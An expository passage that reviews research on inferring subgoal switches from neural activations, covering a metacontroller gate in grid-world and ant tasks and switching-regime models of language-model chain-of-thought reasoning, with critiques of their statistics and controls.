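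This probably also explains why the gate became nearly binary, although the objective has no term for that. A gate that stays slightly open lets noise into the code unless the encoder sends useful information at every step, which incurs a penalty. Closing the gate avoids both the noise and the penalty.

The bottleneck doesn't rule out the opposite collapse, in which a single code covers the whole record. The grid world has 16 training tasks. If they are equally common, a code that identifies the whole task carries log 16 = 2.8 nats, less than the 4.2 nats for three separate subgoals. A metacontroller that could use such a code would open the gate once, at the start.

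The frozen base network seems to prevent this. It has learned to act on the current subgoal, and a fixed linear change to its activations may not be able to convey a whole sequence of subgoals. If the base network is also trained, it can learn to carry out the entire task from one code.

Kobayashi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they trained the base network jointly with the metacontroller, most values of ρ gave a single switch at the start of the record. In this test they trained the grid-world network from scratch, but the ant's network started from its pretrained weights, and the subgoal structure was lost there too.

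When the base network was frozen, the switches matched the subgoals over a range of ρ values. Kobayashi and colleagues plotted prediction error against the amount of information in the codes and found a gap in the curve, where a little more information sharply reduced the error and the gate began to open at changes of subgoal. Because of this gap, many values of ρ lead to the same solution, so an observer wouldn't need to choose ρ exactly.

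### How well the gate matched the true subgoals

The paper shows three example trajectories for each environment. In all of them, the gate stays near 0 and jumps to about 1 when the agent's subgoal changes. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the segmentation as "essentially perfect".

Kobayashi and colleagues counted any gate value above 0.5 as a switch, but they judged by eye whether the pattern of switches fitted the subgoals. Neither the main text nor the appendices give a precision, recall or F1 score for the match. Kobayashi and colleagues could have calculated one over all the records, because they had the true subgoal at every step.

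The environments also make the timing of switches fairly easy to infer. An episode ends as soon as the agent steps on a wrong colour, so in the ant's records every change of subgoal coincides with a visible arrival at a colour, much as passing through a door marks the end of a room policy in Bui and colleagues' building. The metacontroller still had to discover this rule without labels, and in the grid world it also had to ignore the first colour of each pair. But the experts never abandon a subgoal halfway, so the tests don't show whether the gate could detect that kind of switch.

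The base network still developed useful subgoal representations when the expert demonstrations included some random moves. But the metacontroller got worse at finding the sub-policies as the demonstrations got noisier, so Kobayashi and colleagues trained it on especially clean ones. Records of human or animal behaviour would be much noisier.

They also tested whether the codes stand for subgoals. They collected codes that had been active when the ant visited a particular colour, then inserted them in new layouts, forcing a switch at step 30. The ant reached the intended colour in 36% of attempts, compared with 23% without the codes. In another test, the ant had to visit colour 1 immediately after colour 0, an order that never occurred in training. The codes raised its success rate from 10% to 24%.

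These gains show that the codes influence where the ant goes, even in unfamiliar situations. But the ant still missed the intended colour about two times in three, so the codes are far from reliable for steering it. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the codes came from other layouts and from a noisy sampling process.

The metacontroller's sub-policies were much more useful for learning new tasks. An agent rewarded only for completing an entire new sequence of colours learned to do so by choosing codes instead of individual actions. The pretrained network had about a one-in-a-million chance of success when choosing individual actions, and it never learned the task. Agents also failed if the gate was open at every step, if the base network had been trained jointly with the metacontroller, or if CompILE supplied the sub-policies. These results are strong evidence that the sub-policies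 are useful, but only indirect evidence that their boundaries are accurate.

### Smoothing in training, filtering in use

The encoder receives the whole record during training, so the metacontroller performs smoothing rather than filtering. Kobayashi and colleagues chose this design because later moves help to identify the current subgoal. The metacontroller can therefore predict actions better than the base network, which uses only the past. Because the metacontroller has information about later moves, its prediction error in training does not measure how well it would forecast actions from the past alone.

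The gate is closer to a filter, because its inputs are the current activations, a memory of earlier ones and the previous code, none of which comes directly from the future. But the encoder that produced the previous code processed the whole record, so that code could carry some information about when the current subgoal would end. The bottleneck makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In a stricter test, the experiments with rewards, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a policy that uses only past information and kept the trained gate. The agent still learned the new tasks, so the gate can time switches usefully without future information. They say they designed the gate this way because they assumed current activations would be highly informative about switches in these environments. If switches left no immediate trace, such a gate would have the same detection delay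 as any other filter.

When a network acts on its own forecasts, its inputs up to a given step fix its activations at that step, so later moves add no information about them. Smoothing uses later moves to help an observer infer what a demonstrator was doing at an earlier step, but it doesn't help determine what the network's activations represented then.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have replicated these results or run a test on a network with built-in options, where one could compare the gate with the network's own recorded sub-policy. Such a test would distinguish a network's own switches from its beliefs about other agents.

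### Switching models of language-model reasoning

Language models are a harder case. Many write out their reasoning in steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model may set up a problem, calculate, check its work and conclude, but nobody has a true record of when it switches routines, if it has routines at all.

The most detailed study is *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, by Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026). They compared four pairs of models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each pair made up of a base model and a version with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. The models answered questions from four benchmarks, three in mathematics and one covering a wider range of subjects.

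Harrasse and colleagues divided each answer into sentences and recorded the activations at the end of each sentence, from one layer. An encoder reduced these to a short list of numbers, zₜ. They then used EM, with forward and backward passes, to fit a model in which a hidden regime sₜ determines how the numbers change:

zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ + b + noise, with a different A, b and noise level for each regime

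The next regime depends only on the current one. Harrasse and colleagues chose the number of regimes with a statistical criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. These are their averages across the benchmarks:

| Model pair | Regimes in use: base, reasoning | Chance of staying in a regime: base, reasoning | Distance from random switching: base, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.60 |
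| Qwen, 1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| Qwen, 14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.58 |
| Qwen, 32B | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.60 |

A regime with a 0.8 chance of continuing at each sentence lasts about five sentences on average. Regimes became clearly more persistent in only some of the models, despite the paper's title. The two smaller Qwen models mainly changed in how many regimes they used.

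The last column measures how far each row of the switching table is from giving all regimes equal probability. It rose in every pair, and Harrasse and colleagues treat it as the most consistent sign that reasoning models have more structured transitions. But it may add little to the other two columns. If a regime continues with probability p, and none of the K − 1 others has more than a 1/K chance of coming next, the distance is exactly p − 1/K, whatever order the regimes follow. With K set to the number of regimes in use, this formula reproduces all eight averages to within 0.02. For example, it gives 0.82 − 1/4.65 = 0.60 for the Llama reasoning model. The measure therefore doesn't show that particular regimes tend to follow one another.

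Several checks support the claim that the regimes reflect the order of the reasoning. When Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences, the regimes became much less persistent, and the switching model predicted worse than a model with a single regime. The encoder had learned to place neighbouring sentences close together, which could have created persistence artificially, so the researchers trained it on non-adjacent sentences instead. The differences between base and reasoning models remained.

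Another check, in which Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted regimes but shuffled their labels across sentences, is weaker than it looks. Shuffling made prediction much worse, and they conclude that the regimes are real modes of the model. But EM picks labels that fit the data, so shuffling them should worsen the fit even if the true process had no regimes. The labels also come from smoothing, so each one already reflects the next sentence, which it then helps to predict.

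None of these checks rules out the possibility that activations change gradually as a solution progresses. A switching model can divide gradual change into stages, just as it can find a switch in a steadily learning agent. Shuffling the sentences can't distinguish the two explanations, because it destroys smooth progress as well as regimes. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), which sorts reasoning steps into clusters and counts the transitions between them, gives some reason for concern. Some clusters occur mostly at the start of an answer and others mostly at the end, and the order of the clusters closely follows the position of the steps in the text. A fairer test would compare the switching model with one in which the activations change smoothly with position.

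The number of regimes is also uncertain. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) fitted a similar model to the sentence-level activations of eight models on seven benchmarks and found four regimes. Their reduced, 40-dimensional description captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so the regimes would miss any structure in the other half.

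Harrasse and colleagues also intervened in the models, as Kobayashi and colleagues did. They periodically nudged a base model's activations towards the transitions typical of its reasoning version, and it then did better on hard problems that it had consistently failed. This supports the claim that the fitted dynamics affect the model's answers better than the comparison with shuffled labels does. But nudging activations towards those of a better model might help even if neither model has distinct regimes.

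In a practical test, they used the regimes to choose among partly finished answers. The method starts four answers, stops each a quarter of the way through, and continues the one with the best score, which depends partly on how long the answer has spent in regimes associated with failure. It then generates further attempts and picks a final answer. It beat the usual method of taking the most common answer in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and the average gain over all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain, from 87.5% to 100%, came where the usual method's results varied widely (a standard deviation of 21.7 points). The regimes therefore help predict which answers will fail, but this test doesn't check whether they show when the model switched.

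To interpret the regimes, Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence with a stage of reasoning. Different stages tended to fall in different regimes. But the labels describe the text, and their agreement with the regimes doesn't measure whether the boundaries are correctly timed. The regimes also describe how activations change from one sentence to the next, whereas a sub-policy is a rule for choosing actions. Harrasse and colleagues make no claim about models that use tools or act as agents over long periods, where sub-policies would matter most.

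Timing is easier to check when a switch is visible in the text, because researchers can look for signs of it in the activations before it appears. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) studies models that list items from a category. A list of animals, for example, might move from pets to birds. The study trains a simple classifier on the activations just before each item to predict whether the model will stay in the current group or switch. It also reports that activations for particular concepts predict switches into particular groups, and that changing those activations influences the switches. But a change of group needn't be a change of sub-policy, since one routine for listing animals could produce both the pets and the birds.
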